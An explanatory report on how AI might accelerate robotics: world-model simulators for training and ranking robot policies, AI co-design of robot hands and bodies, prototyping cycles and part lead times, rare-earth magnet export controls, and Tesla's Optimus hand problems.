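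Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, compared the two kinds of simulator directly. They started with a VLA trained on human demonstrations, then improved it by reinforcement learning, either in a conventional simulator built to match the robot or in a world model. A real robot then tried each task 50 times:

| Task | Demonstrations only | Plus conventional simulator | Plus world model |
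|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an aubergine in a sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an aubergine in a basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |
| Average | 28.5% | 45% | 67.5% |

Training in the world model worked far better than training in the conventional simulator, even though only the latter included replicas of the test scenes. The two versions used different rewards, however, so the simulators may not explain the whole difference. A soft grip on an aubergine can also succeed despite many errors that would make a plug insertion fail.

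*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), by another team, reports a similar improvement. Practice with a world model raised average success on four real tasks from 43 to 75 percent. Success on Push-T, which depends on how a block slides across a table, rose from 23 to only 49 percent.

### Ranking policies before a physical test

World models can also save robot time by predicting which policies are worth testing. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team adapted a video generator to predict how eight policies would perform, then checked the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. It could simulate only eight seconds at a time, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper touched something else.

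The team used the same model to look for dangerous behaviour. When told to close a laptop with scissors lying on it, a simulated robot closed the lid on the scissors, and a real robot later did the same with props. Such tests are a good use of simulation because the physical version can break a screen or hurt someone.

Researchers usually judge these models by the correlation, r, between predicted and real success rates. An r of 1 means the two rates rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Recent results are high. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task, while two other models scored 0.33 and 0.67 on the same test. *Physical Canvas* (2026), which predicts touch as well as images, averages 0.885 over four tasks. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 across six policies, but its test was easier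 because the model received each policy's complete sequence of actions, so the policy didn't have to react to the predicted images. An arm that goes back to the table has probably dropped something, so the actions alone partly reveal whether the policy succeeded.

A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted rates are right. The line that best fits *ProWorld*'s results is

predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5

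with both in percent. A policy that really succeeds 10 percent of the time would get a prediction of about 19 percent, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time would get about 84. This does no harm if the aim is only to rank them.

A bigger problem is that correlations look best when the policies are very different. Developers need more help choosing between similar policies, such as two that succeed 80 and 85 percent of the time, which took about 900 real attempts with each policy in the earlier example. They rarely need help choosing between success rates of 30 and 85 percent. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced its average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, mostly by showing fewer successes after failed grasps. *PrimeSim* (2026) reached 2.8 points, but a model it used for comparison underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. Both teams checked their predictions against a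 conventional simulator, not a real robot. With errors of this size, developers can use a world model to rule out the worst policies, but they still need trials on real robots to choose between the best ones.

### Does a world model need the trials it is meant to replace?

The circularity objection to synthetic data also applies to world models. Suppose a world model is trained on a thousand recordings of people successfully inserting plugs, and a new policy aims two millimetres too far to the left. The recordings include almost no examples of pins hitting the plastic, so the model may well predict that the plug goes in, and a policy trained in that model would learn that aim doesn't matter. Correcting the model requires recordings of failed insertions with real plugs, which means running the physical trials that simulation was meant to replace.

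Researchers who build world models agree with much of this. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) say that existing models are too optimistic because their training data contains mostly successes, and that the models get small but critical details of contact wrong. These researchers reply that a modest amount of the right data can fix the problem, since a network trained on some examples of plugs slipping can then simulate many more.

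*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested what kind of data helps train a world model. A robot played with objects unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time, while one AI model suggested tasks and a VLA attempted them, often clumsily. A world model trained on six hours of this play had about a sixth less error in its images of missed grasps than one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. Increasing the play to 30 hours barely improved those images further, though it helped more with objects that slipped. A policy that then practised in the play-trained model improved its real-world success rate by up to 65 percent.

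Guo and colleagues alternated between real and simulated practice. A real robot attempted tasks such as scooping nuts and opening books. The team used the results to correct the world model, which then generated many more attempts for the policy to learn from. The success rate rose 39.2 percentage points above that of the original policy. The generated attempts contributed 11.6 of those points, which implies that about 70 percent of the gain came from the real attempts.

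World models can therefore add something to their data, but the objection is right that they still need real contact. They may need it repeatedly, because a policy makes new kinds of mistakes as it improves. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) therefore feeds each new policy's attempts back into the model. *WMPO* (2025) claims that training in a world model "eliminates the need for costly real-world interactions", but that can be true only where the model has already seen enough of the relevant contacts, and with a new hand and new sensors it would at first have seen almost none.

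### When physical trials become a final check

AI researchers could improve much of this without using a robot. They could choose better ranges for randomisation, build simulated scenes from video as the Berkeley team's agents did for the sponge, and look for policies that succeed only by exploiting a simulator error. They could also train networks to correct a conventional simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues describe several that learn the difference between the simulator's predictions and a real robot's behaviour, including the effects of friction and bending that the equations leave out. This requires some real measurements, but an AI could choose the most informative pushes and grasps.

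The share of improvement that comes from real attempts measures how far simulation has replaced physical trials. That share was about 70 percent for Guo and colleagues. For simulation to replace physical trials, it would have to fall close to zero, both on easy tasks and on tasks that depend on contact. To test this, researchers could freeze a simulator, let people outside the laboratory choose new objects and tasks, train policies entirely in simulation, and publish predicted success rates before trying the policies on real robots. If the real rates came within a percentage point or two of the predictions, even for the best policies, and another week of practice on real robots added almost nothing, physical trials would no longer be the main source of learning.

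The check would still take some robot time, but at 20 seconds an attempt, ten arms could complete a run of 3,000 successes in under two hours.

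## AI design of robot bodies

Ten existing robot arms can test a new control policy in an afternoon, but when a job is beyond what a robot's hand can do, someone has to design and build a better hand. AI could shorten the design work by searching through possible robot bodies in simulation. How much that helps depends on how often a body that works in simulation also works when built.

### Why every body needs its own policy

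Engineers usually design a robot first and train its policy afterwards, whereas co-design optimises the two together. This is difficult because nobody can judge a body without a policy to move it. An excellent hand with a bad policy drops things, so it looks like a bad hand. Fay, Djapri and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Embodied Co-Design for Dexterous Hands*, therefore treat co-design as one search inside another. For each candidate body, find its best policy, then choose the body whose best policy scores highest:

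G* = argmax_G [ max_π J(π, G) ]

G is a body, π is a policy, and J(π, G) is the average total reward when body G uses policy π. The part in brackets is the highest J that body G can reach, and G* is the body for which this value is highest.

The inner search makes this slow. Fay and colleagues needed two hours to train a policy that turns a cube with the LEAP hand, an inexpensive research hand. At two hours each, the 2,000 designs in their own search would have taken 4,000 hours, or more than five months on one machine. Trying every combination of twelve dimensions with three possible values each would mean testing 531,441 hands, which would take about 121 years.

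Engineers usually can't reuse a robot's old control policy after changing its body. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a changed body has different sensors and motors, so an ordinary neural network no longer matches them and needs substantial retraining.

Fay and colleagues avoided most of this work by training a shared policy on thousands of random hands, with a description of each hand as an input. They used this policy to score each new design quickly, and only the best design got further training. The search took about 6.5 hours. But the quick scores were rough. Further training cut the best hand's time for a full turn of an object from 3.4 seconds to 1.9, so the search might have rejected another hand that would have done better with more training.

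### From evolution to language models

The oldest method is artificial evolution. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims simulated creatures made of blocks, each with its own small controller. His program kept the ones that swam or walked best, then varied and recombined them. Evolution needs only a way to score each body, but most of the bodies it tries are useless.

RoboGrammar, from 2020, spends less time on impossible bodies. It assembles each robot by rules, such as one that adds a joint and another segment to a leg, so every result can be built. A network learns to predict which half-finished bodies are worth completing. In Fay and colleagues' comparison, RoboGrammar searched for 23 hours, and its best hand took 24 seconds for a full turn. However, its developers designed it for walking robots, which need less delicate control.

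Transform2Act, from 2021, combines the search for a body with the search for a way to control it. At the start of each simulated attempt, a single policy adds or removes limbs and sets their sizes, then controls the resulting body. The reward for moving well trains the policy at both stages, so no body needs its own training run. The tests used simulated creatures, not physical robots.

Another approach uses a simulator that calculates how the robot's performance would change if any part of its body were slightly bigger or stiffer. The program changes the whole body in whatever way improves performance most, then repeats the process. In *Efficient automatic design of robots*, Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues (2023) used this method to turn a random, legless simulated lump into a walking robot within seconds on an ordinary computer. They then cast the design in silicone rubber with air-filled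 muscles, and the physical robot also walked.

This approach only refines designs close to its starting point. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024) criticises such methods for never exploring more distant designs, and describes automatic robot design as still "in its infancy" after three decades.

Language models start with some knowledge of engineering. *RoboMoRe* (Fang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose varied pairs of robot bodies and reward functions, then refine the best pairs, and reports better results than human designs on eight tasks. *Task2Hand* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages much of the process. It designs a hand, checks it for collisions and trains its policy, but asks a person to choose the next direction when progress stalls. The resulting four-fingered hand succeeded on 70.8 percent of attempts with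 a cylinder, compared with 51.6 percent for a LEAP hand trained the same way.

### An obstacle course for AI-designed robots

The largest physical test of such designs is *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), from MIT. It gave four coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, a stock of about 3,000 parts that fit together like toy bricks. The agents could also use motors and design one part for 3D printing. Each robot had to cross an obstacle, such as a wall, a gap or a rope, at one of three levels of difficulty. The robots had no sensors and followed a timed program. People built every design that passed this test in simulation. The 135 robots took an estimated 240 hours to build, repair and test.

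In the first attempt, fifteen designs passed in a simulator based on published data about the parts, but none crossed the real obstacle in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, frames sagged, joints pulled apart and gears disengaged. One type of connecting pin resisted less than a fifth of the twisting force that the simulator assumed.

Opus 5.5 then requested simple measurements, such as hanging bricks from a joint until it gave way, and corrected the simulator using these and videos of the failures. After that, 66 percent of the designs that passed in simulation also worked in reality (77 percent at the easiest level and 42 percent at the hardest).

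Next, the agents watched videos of their own failures at the two easier levels and redesigned the robots. This raised the share of successful designs at those levels from 73 to 93 percent. For example, one robot with spoked wheels crossed a row of bumps in simulation, but its wheels spun against a ridge on the real course. Opus 5.5 lowered the simulated friction until the wheels spun in simulation too, then designed a robot with slower, stronger rotating legs that got across.

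This is good evidence that AI can reduce how many rounds of physical testing a design needs, which matters a lot if those rounds set the pace of a project. But each redesigned robot faced the same obstacle that the agent had just watched the previous version fail on. The robot needed to succeed only once in up to three tries, and it didn't have to last longer than the test.

Two conventional methods, random and evolutionary search, passed none of the tasks when given the same 30 simulations per task as the agents, which passed an average of 95 percent of the easiest ones. The agents' advantage seems to come from prior engineering knowledge. Opus 5.5, the strongest agent, tried the fewest ideas and succeeded with its first one in 57 percent of its runs. Nehme and colleagues didn't compare the agents with human engineers, so nobody knows whether the agents would do better.

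Combining abilities in one body was much harder. Each agent could design separate robots for nine or ten of the easiest obstacles, but no agent working alone designed a single robot that could cross more than six of the ten. Bumps require clearance under the body, a narrow bridge requires wheels that are close together, and a rope requires a light robot that can hang. A general-purpose hand has similar conflicts, since it must be strong enough to hold a frying pan and precise enough to handle a needle.

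### Hands that people printed and tried

Fay and colleagues built their best hand from 3D-printed parts and commercial servo motors. It has three evenly spaced fingers and was tested on turning objects in its grasp without cameras or touch sensors. It could turn 15 of 17 unfamiliar objects, including pine cones, while a human-shaped hand made from the same kinds of parts could turn three. It took 13 seconds to turn a tennis ball all the way around, compared with 25 seconds for the human-shaped hand.

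The simulation ranked the hands correctly but overestimated their speed. With the policy that the team used on the real hand, the three-fingered design took 3.4 seconds per turn in simulation, but the real hand took between 5 and 15 seconds on the objects for which the team lists times. Designing, printing, assembling and deploying a hand took about 21 hours, including 12 for printing. That is very quick, although the team had already designed the joints, fingertips and motor mounts that the program combined.

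*Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a different aim, to build a hand that can put its fingertips wherever people put theirs. A program searched for a two-fingered hand that could reproduce more than four million frames of human thumb and index finger movement. The hand's average fingertip error was 0.24 millimetres with six motors and 2.84 with five, compared with 7.40 and 31.17 for two commercial hands.

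These figures come from geometry and cover only how accurately the hand places two fingertips. They don't show how hard it can squeeze or how long its printed joints will last, which also matter in a commercial hand. But the team also printed the hand as a single piece with working joints and attached the motors. Under teleoperation, it could pinch and lift a paper-thin napkin as long as the operator kept the fingertips in contact.

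Co-design has also produced a small humanoid robot, described in *BRIDGE* (2026), that is 88 centimetres tall, weighs 13 kilograms and costs about $1,500. The search started with the smallest available motor in every joint and used a larger one where the robot couldn't keep up with recorded human movements. It used torque limits the team had measured rather than the manufacturers' ideal figures. The finished design beat three existing small humanoids at human-like movement, though by the team's own measure. People made important choices before the search, such as keeping the robot under 90 centimetres and removing two waist joints to make room for the battery.

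Results for soft robots are similar so far. *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) cites soft grippers that outperformed manual designs in physical tests after researchers optimised their stiffness and grasps together. In *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026), a language model designed flexible robots that bend like an elephant's trunk. The three that the team built performed real tasks, but a significant gap remained between simulation and reality.

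### What the calculations leave out

All these designs use known materials and mostly standard motors, and their tests lasted minutes. A robot hand doing paid work has to last much longer, and some of the factors that determine its durability are hard to calculate.

An AI can calculate how much heat the motors in a robot's hand will produce, but someone has to measure how fast that heat escapes. In an electric motor, torque is roughly proportional to current, while heat is proportional to the square of the current, so a finger that grips twice as hard produces about four times as much heat in the same small space. How fast the heat escapes depends on the glue, the housing and small gaps between parts.

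Wiring causes trouble because cables have to cross moving joints. If a finger bends every ten seconds for 16 hours a day, its cable bends about 2 million times a year. A simulator can show whether the cable fits, but it can't reliably predict when the cable will break without data from tests on similar cables. Reliably predicting wear in gears and rubber fingertips also takes test data.

Making a design easy to manufacture may suit AI better. Agents in *RoboBuilder* used 2.6 times as many pieces as the successful design with the fewest pieces for the same task, and in a typical robot, earlier parts obstructed about 20 of the later ones. But nobody had rewarded the agents for easy assembly. A program can count pieces and check whether a hand or tool can reach a screw, so better instructions might fix many of these problems.

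New materials are harder to design with AI. Inference Magazine expects AI to be very useful for finding materials and modelling their behaviour, but notes that the models need data from physical experiments. Fay and colleagues list materials, flexibility and actuator type among the factors they left out of their search.

### Muscles, skin and drives

The British research agency ARIA runs a programme that illustrates these limits. According to ARIA's *Robot Dexterity*, the programme has £94 million and has funded 26 teams. Some work on automated design, including one that is building a "rational automated design agent", but many are trying to invent parts that don't exist yet, so no program could select them from a catalogue.

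Better actuators are one goal. *Robot Actuators* (2025), from the British technology trade association techUK, explains that electric motors are most efficient when they spin fast with little torque, but robots often need slow, strong movements. Gearboxes make this conversion but add weight, cost and inertia, so ARIA is funding artificial muscles, drives that transmit force through magnets, and other designs that need no gearbox.

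The American company Artimus Robotics makes one kind of artificial muscle. A voltage pulls two electrodes together, which squeezes liquid through a soft pouch and changes the pouch's shape. In ARIA's *Smarter Robot Bodies, one year on*, the company says it has increased the muscle's force per unit of weight tenfold since the project began. It still needs help with slow manufacturing steps.

Artimus's partners at the University of Bristol simulate a finger with its artificial muscles before anyone builds one. They say in ARIA's *New material systems for HASEL actuators* (2025) that converting the drawings into a working simulation took longer than they expected, and that automating this would let them compare designs quickly. A coding agent could probably do much of that work. But Artimus has mostly used plastic films that other companies developed for capacitors, and it expects large gains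 from materials designed for its own muscles, which someone has to make and test.

Electronic skin has a similar mix of problems. Touchlab, a British company, has put its skin on the fingertips of a Shadow robot hand, and in one experiment an AI model used the skin's signals to help a robot hold melting ice. Touchlab's founder says in ARIA's *Giving robot hands a sense of slip* (2026) that touch sensors can work well in the laboratory but still wear out too quickly, give inconsistent readings or be hard to integrate.

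The work divides roughly like this:

| Part | What AI could mostly do by computation | What needs a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial muscles | Simulate fingers, write controllers, compare shapes | Make new films and measure their force and lifetime |
| Electronic skin | Arrange the sensors, recognise slipping from their signals | Find out how the skin wears and whether its readings drift |
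| Gearless drives | Arrange magnets for the most force per kilogram | Measure heat, losses and wear in a small prototype |

AI may contribute most to magnetic drives, because physicists understand magnetic forces well enough to calculate them accurately. With a new polymer, the properties that go into the calculation are themselves unknown. AI could still choose better experiments in both cases, so the laboratory column limits progress without fixing its speed. (ARIA has also found demand for complete systems that combine the new parts, and ARIA is spending its extra money on getting those into real use.)

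### Must robots look like people?

Engineers could avoid the difficulty of copying a human hand by designing something different. *Robot Dexterity* (Read, 2024), the programme's founding document, argues that engineers should develop bodies and control together, as evolution does, but without imitating animals. Birds build elaborate nests with a beak that works like a simple pincer. A robot could have cameras in its fingertips or grip with an adhesive like a gecko's.

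Read also objects to judging a robot's body by whether a person can pilot it. People are so good at adapting that a pilot may succeed with clumsy hardware, and engineers may then spend years and a lot of computing power trying to match the pilot. A successful pilot test still shows that a task is possible, but a different body might make the same task much easier to control.

Fay and colleagues' three-fingered hand supports Read's view, at least for one task. But *BRIDGE* argues that human movement is the largest source of training data, so robots built to move like people will make the best use of it. A simpler hand that grips well but can't learn from video of people might need far more data from robots. The two-fingered hand from the fingertip study is a sensible compromise because it uses human data without copying the whole hand.

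Designers can change the workplace as well as the robot. A robot arm that misses a socket by a millimetre needs good touch sensing to find the holes, but funnel-shaped edges three millimetres wide would guide the plug's pins in. Warehouses already do something similar by using flat, wheeled robots to carry whole shelves to workers, so that no machine has to walk down an aisle. Read's survey of industries fits this idea, since robots are most common in high-volume manufacturing, which has the most predictable surroundings, and rare in homes, which have the least.

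If AI designed the product, the workstation and the machine together, it might automate many jobs with grippers that exist today. New factories are the best candidates. Homes are much harder, because someone would have to replace billions of sockets, drawers and stairs that were made for people.

Specialised machines also lose some of the benefits of mass production. If moulds and other tools for a robot cost $2 million, they add $20 to the cost of each of 100,000 identical robots, but $4,000 to each of 500 specialised ones. Printing reduces this extra cost for small parts. People who favour humanoids expect one body made in huge numbers to be cheaper than hundreds of machines that each fit their job better. *RoboBuilder*'s results suggest that AI is currently much better at designing the specialised machines.

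### A contest over bottle lids

Rich Walker, a director of Shadow Robot, suggests judging robot hands by whether they can reliably unscrew lids of different sizes and materials. A contest between AI agents and an experienced team of hand designers could use that test. Both sides would get the same specification, budget and workshop, and each hand would have to open 100,000 lids without a repair, which would take almost 12 days at ten seconds per lid. An independent laboratory would count how many prototypes each side needed.

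Sceptics should become more optimistic if the agents' second prototype passed and the experienced team needed six. They should become more optimistic still if the successful hand depended on a muscle or skin that the agents had invented, because AI would then have shortened the materials work too. Optimists should expect slower progress if the agents needed almost as many prototypes as the human team, especially if each failure came from wear, heat or a broken cable that the agents' simulator had not predicted.

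A different trial would test the argument for redesigned workplaces. AI agents could redesign one existing job, including the product and the workstation, so that the simplest possible machine could do it. Another team would put a general-purpose robot into the unchanged workplace. The company would then compare how much each solution cost, including any rebuilding, and how long each took to reach full output.

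## Prototyping cycles and component lead times

A team that needs six prototypes to get a durable robot hand will finish in about four months if each takes three weeks, but in more than two years if each takes twenty. Much of the difference comes from lead times, the waits between ordering parts and receiving them. AI can speed up the engineers' work and spending more can remove many of the waits, but a few steps take about the same time for every team.

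### From a drawing to a tested hand

Suppose the motors in a robot's palm overheat and the small screws that pull its fingers wear out. The engineers decide to move the motors into the forearm, where they can cool more easily, and connect them to the fingers with tendons. They need new housings, screws, bearings, cables and rubber fingertips.

They first draw the parts, check that nothing collides, and simulate the forces and the heat. Once they have placed the orders, a machine shop might cut the aluminium housings in a week or two while a technician casts the fingertips in silicone, which usually cures within a day. But nobody can finish the hand until the last part arrives, which is probably the screw. Moog (2023), a maker of precision motion systems, promised industrial customers its most popular roller screws, with a shaft made to order, within six weeks. (Those screws are 15 to 39 millimetres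 thick, much too big for a finger, so six weeks is only a guide.)

After assembling the hand, technicians look for pinched cables, misaligned gears and faulty sensors. Then they put it on a test rig to wear it out. A finger bends roughly 2.1 million times in a working year, and a rig that bends it once a second, day and night, reaches that number in 24 days.

| Step | People only (weeks) | With AI (weeks) | With AI and plenty of money (weeks) |
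|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing and simulation | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Waiting for the slowest part | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Assembly | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Debugging | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Endurance test | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 15.5 | 12 | 6 |
| Revisions per year | 3.4 | 4.3 | 8.7 |

The six-week wait comes from Moog's offer and the test time from the calculation above. The other numbers are assumptions. On these figures, AI alone saves three and a half weeks, mostly on drawing and simulation. Spending more money saves another six weeks, five of them by getting parts sooner. The endurance test then takes more than half of the remaining time, as expected from the speed-up formula.

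### What AI and money can each do

A prototyping cycle can be short when nobody has to wait for a custom part. Fay and colleagues' three-fingered hand was finished in 21 hours, though it didn't have to be durable enough to last a year.

AI might help most by choosing parts that are already in stock. Machine Design's *Planetary roller screws* explains that few companies make these screws and that their flanges and hole patterns differ, so an engineer who loses one supplier has almost no chance of finding an exact replacement. Switching means redrawing everything around the screw. A human team might rather wait six weeks for the original screw than do that work, but an AI could redraw the joint for each of ten screws in stock, simulate all ten versions and order the best screw the same afternoon.

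This approach makes the joint bulkier or heavier. Fictiv, which sells manufactured parts, recommends fully custom machining or moulding only for a company's own structures where weight is critical. A robot's hip probably has room for a slightly larger standard bearing, but a finger may not.

AI can also narrow down a fault by comparing each motor's current, temperature and position with the simulated values, but a technician still has to open the hand and replace the cable. The last column allows half a week for debugging, on the assumption that the first repair usually works and a spare cable is on hand.

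Money matters because parts usually spend much longer in a queue than on a machine. In a simple model of a workshop where jobs arrive at random, the average wait before work starts is

u / (1 − u) × the average length of a job

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. If jobs take a day on average, a machine that is busy 95 percent of the time keeps customers waiting for 19 days, while one that is busy half the time keeps them waiting for one. An independent workshop would struggle to survive with its machines idle half the time. A robot company can afford that in its own workshop if a month's delay costs more than the machine.

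Keeping spare parts in stock is an even cheaper fix. Robotics Center's *Humanoid Robot Supply Chain in 2026*, a guide from a company that sells robots, describes a fleet out of action because a finger pad had torn and replacements took six weeks. The company has a commercial interest in recommending spares, but the advice is sensible.

Companies can also afford to test many variants at once. Humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* (2026), the free preview of a paid market report, puts the cost of a pair of hands for Tesla's Optimus humanoid robot at $9,500. At that price, twenty pairs would cost $190,000.

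### Rubber, glue and two million bends

AI and money do little to shorten steps that depend on chemistry or wear. Glue and rubber cure faster in an oven, but too much heat can warp plastic parts or weaken magnets.

Engineers also use heat to test whether a rubber fingertip will turn brittle with age. By a common rule of thumb, chemical ageing doubles in speed for every 10 °C rise in temperature. An oven at 55 °C therefore ages the rubber 2³, or 8, times as fast as it would age at 25 °C, and reproduces a year of ageing in six and a half weeks. At 85 °C the rule gives less than six days, but at that temperature the rubber may fail in a way that it never would in use.

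Bending a finger faster has a similar drawback. At five bends a second, the 2.1 million bends would take five days, but the motor and tendon would get much hotter than they do in normal use. Humanoid.guide says that cables in humanoids must survive more than 10 million bends, which would take almost four months at one a second.

A team can build the next hand while these tests run, and an AI could compare early signs of wear with records from older hands. The risk is that the tendon frays in the third week, when the team is already working on the next hand with the same tendon.

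### Why some parts are slow to arrive

Delivery times for similar parts vary widely. Thomson and McMaster-Carr offer some parts within two weeks, while Bearings Direct's *When Off-the-Shelf Parts Are Not Enough* puts the wait for a fully custom bearing at up to four months. The trade publication RoboticsTomorrow reports waits of up to a year for many of the chips used in robots.

| Part | Wait | Source |
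|---|---|---|
| Prototype ball screw, for selected customers | 2 weeks | Thomson |
| Standard actuator, with roller screws kept in stock | 15 days | Machine Design |
| Roller screw with a custom shaft | Up to 6 weeks | Moog |
| Crossed-roller bearing from a catalogue | 1–2 weeks | McMaster-Carr |
| Bearing with simple changes | 2–4 weeks | Bearings Direct |
| Fully custom bearing | 8–16 weeks | Bearings Direct |
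| Chips for motor control, sensors and power | 26–52 weeks | RoboticsTomorrow |

Most of these figures are sellers' promises, and a small laboratory may not be one of Thomson's selected customers. Humanoid.guide gives a much longer wait, 14 months, in a passage about roller screws and gears, but it is unclear which part this refers to. If the screw took that long, the 15.5-week revision would take about 70 weeks.

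Roller screws turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Several threaded rollers sit between the shaft and the nut and share the load, so the screw can push hard for its size. But manufacturers have to grind matching threads on all of these parts very precisely. Humanoid.guide expects a shortage of thread-grinding capacity to limit supply until 2027 or 2028.

Many robot joints use a strain-wave gear, in which an oval disc turns inside a thin, flexible toothed cup and presses its teeth into a rigid ring. If the cup has 100 teeth and the ring has 102, the motor turns 50 times for each turn of the joint. The cup must flex on every turn of the motor without cracking, and its teeth must fit with almost no play. According to *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, manufacturers need special tools, precise measuring equipment and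 long qualification tests before they can add capacity. Humanoid.guide reports that one grinding machine makes only six to eight of the oval discs a day.

A different manufacturing process could ease this shortage. Humanoid.guide's *Schaeffler targets 2027 for humanoid gearbox production* reports that Schaeffler, a German supplier, has finished validation tests on strain-wave gears that it forms into shape instead of cutting. Mass production is due to start in 2027.

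Force sensors are slow for another reason. A six-axis sensor measures pushes in three directions and twists about three axes through tiny changes in the shape of a metal part. Its readings follow

F = C v

where v is a list of six electrical signals, F is the six forces and twists, and C is a table of 36 numbers. No two sensors deform in exactly the same way, so the maker has to load each one in many directions to find its C. McKinsey says that few suppliers do this work and that they have automated little of it.

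McKinsey also reports that suppliers won't build dedicated production lines without large, predictable orders, which robot makers can't promise while their designs are changing. AI that redesigned a joint every month could make this worse, unless it kept the same gears and screws across versions. Many companies respond by developing their own actuators, which gives them more control over revisions but means each company must pay the full cost of the machinery.

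### Magnets that need an export licence

Most robot motors use neodymium magnets, which are very strong for their size. Manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium, two other rare-earth metals, so the magnets keep their strength when hot. McKinsey estimates that China does about 69 percent of the world's rare-earth mining and has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for processing and refining magnet materials.

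In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets that contain them. Under Chinese regulations, the commerce ministry can take up to 45 working days, or nine weeks, to decide on an application, compared with the six-week wait for a custom screw. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that magnet shortages have affected Optimus production, according to McKinsey.

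China announced much broader controls in October 2025. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* describes one of the rules, which required foreign companies to get a licence for products containing more than 0.1 percent Chinese material. China suspended the October measures a month later, after a summit with the United States, but kept the April licences. Chinese rare-earth exports rose 75 percent between September and October, after falling for three months.

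The suspension was for a year, but on 9 November 2026 China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes a separate extension, to 27 January, which covers gallium, germanium and some other materials bound for the United States. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, told the broadcaster that the general licensing requirements remain. So at the end of November 2026 a robot maker outside China still needed a licence for many heat-resistant magnets, and didn't know whether the broader rules would return in January.

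For prototypes, the magnet export controls are more of a planning problem than a shortage. Twenty robot hands use little magnet material, and a team can stockpile common sizes. It can also use neodymium magnets without dysprosium or terbium, which generally fall outside the April rules. These magnets start to lose strength at lower temperatures, so they need a cooler or larger motor. The controls are most disruptive when an engineer wants a new magnet shape by next week. A team in China avoids this delay because it doesn't need an export licence.

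### The Optimus hand

The Optimus hand has taken Tesla years, even though the company has plenty of money and its own AI researchers. Tesla showed a walking prototype in September 2022 and a second generation in December 2023. In late 2024 it showed a hand with 22 independent movements, twice as many as before. *Tesla halts Optimus robot production plans as hardware woes mount* reports that Tesla had moved the actuators into the forearm to improve precision. This added weight, so the company had to look for lighter materials.

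By the end of May 2025 Tesla had built almost 1,000 robots, according to Liao and Wang's sources. In mid-June it stopped ordering parts because joint motors were overheating and transmissions wore out too soon, and it planned to spend about two months on a redesign. But in October TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025) relayed a report that Tesla had temporarily halted assembly and was storing robot bodies without hands or forearms. Particle.news' *Tesla Pushes Back Optimus Design Freeze* says the deadline for finalizing the third-generation design then slipped to early 2026. It also relays a supply-chain source's claim that the hands lasted only about six weeks in sorting work.

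By September 2026 Tesla was making several hundred Optimus robots a week, up from several dozen in the second quarter, according to TradingPedia's *Optimus Scale-Up Slows as Robotic Hands Limit Output* (2026). Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată* reports that the robot's hand and forearm contain more than 100 small parts, that workers still assemble much of it by hand, and that some touch sensors have failed. Tesla plans to put the next version's sensors in a replaceable glove. That should shorten revisions, because engineers could change the glove without rebuilding the hand.

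*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Tesla engineer still named the hand and the custom gears as unsettled parts of the design. Musk said Tesla also had to make sure that the robot doesn't wear out after a month. He now expects deliveries to outside companies around the end of 2027. In April 2024 he had promised them for 2025 (Morris, 2024), so the expected date is still roughly a year away.

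Missed targets are weak evidence because Musk's targets are so ambitious, and many of the details come from unnamed sources. The faults are more informative. Better simulation could probably have predicted the extra weight in the forearm and much of the overheating. It would have been harder to predict which touch sensors fail after weeks of use, or which tiny screws an assembly machine puts in crooked. Tesla plans to lease its first robots to outside customers partly so it can take them back for mechanical changes, which suggests it expects to find more faults this way.

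### How quickly companies bring out new robots

Other companies' announcements give a rough idea of the normal pace:

| Company | Announced versions | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics | Electric Atlas, April 2024; production version, January 2026 | 21 months |
| Figure | Figure 02, August 2024; Figure 03, October 2025 | 14 months |
| Unitree, full-size robots | H1, August 2023; H2, October 2025 | 26 months |
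| Unitree, all humanoids | H1, August 2023; G1, May 2024; R1, July 2025; H2, October 2025 | 3 to 14 months |

Robot makers revise their hardware more often than their public launches show. Figure, an American start-up founded in 2022, announced its second robot with what it called its fourth-generation hands. That is nearly two generations of hands a year, twice the rate at which it was launching whole robots. Unitree, a Chinese company that makes many of its own motors and gears, launched four humanoids in 26 months by developing different models in parallel. But its full-size line took longer to reach a second generation than Figure took between robot generations.

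Companies spend part of the launch interval preparing for production. According to Humanoid.guide, switching to tools such as moulds cut the time Figure needed to make a part by a factor of more than 30,000, equivalent to going from a week to 20 seconds. But a hardened steel mould commonly takes a month or more to make, and changing the part afterwards may require a new mould. A company that wants to revise its robot every few weeks should delay buying moulds, even though each robot will cost more without them.

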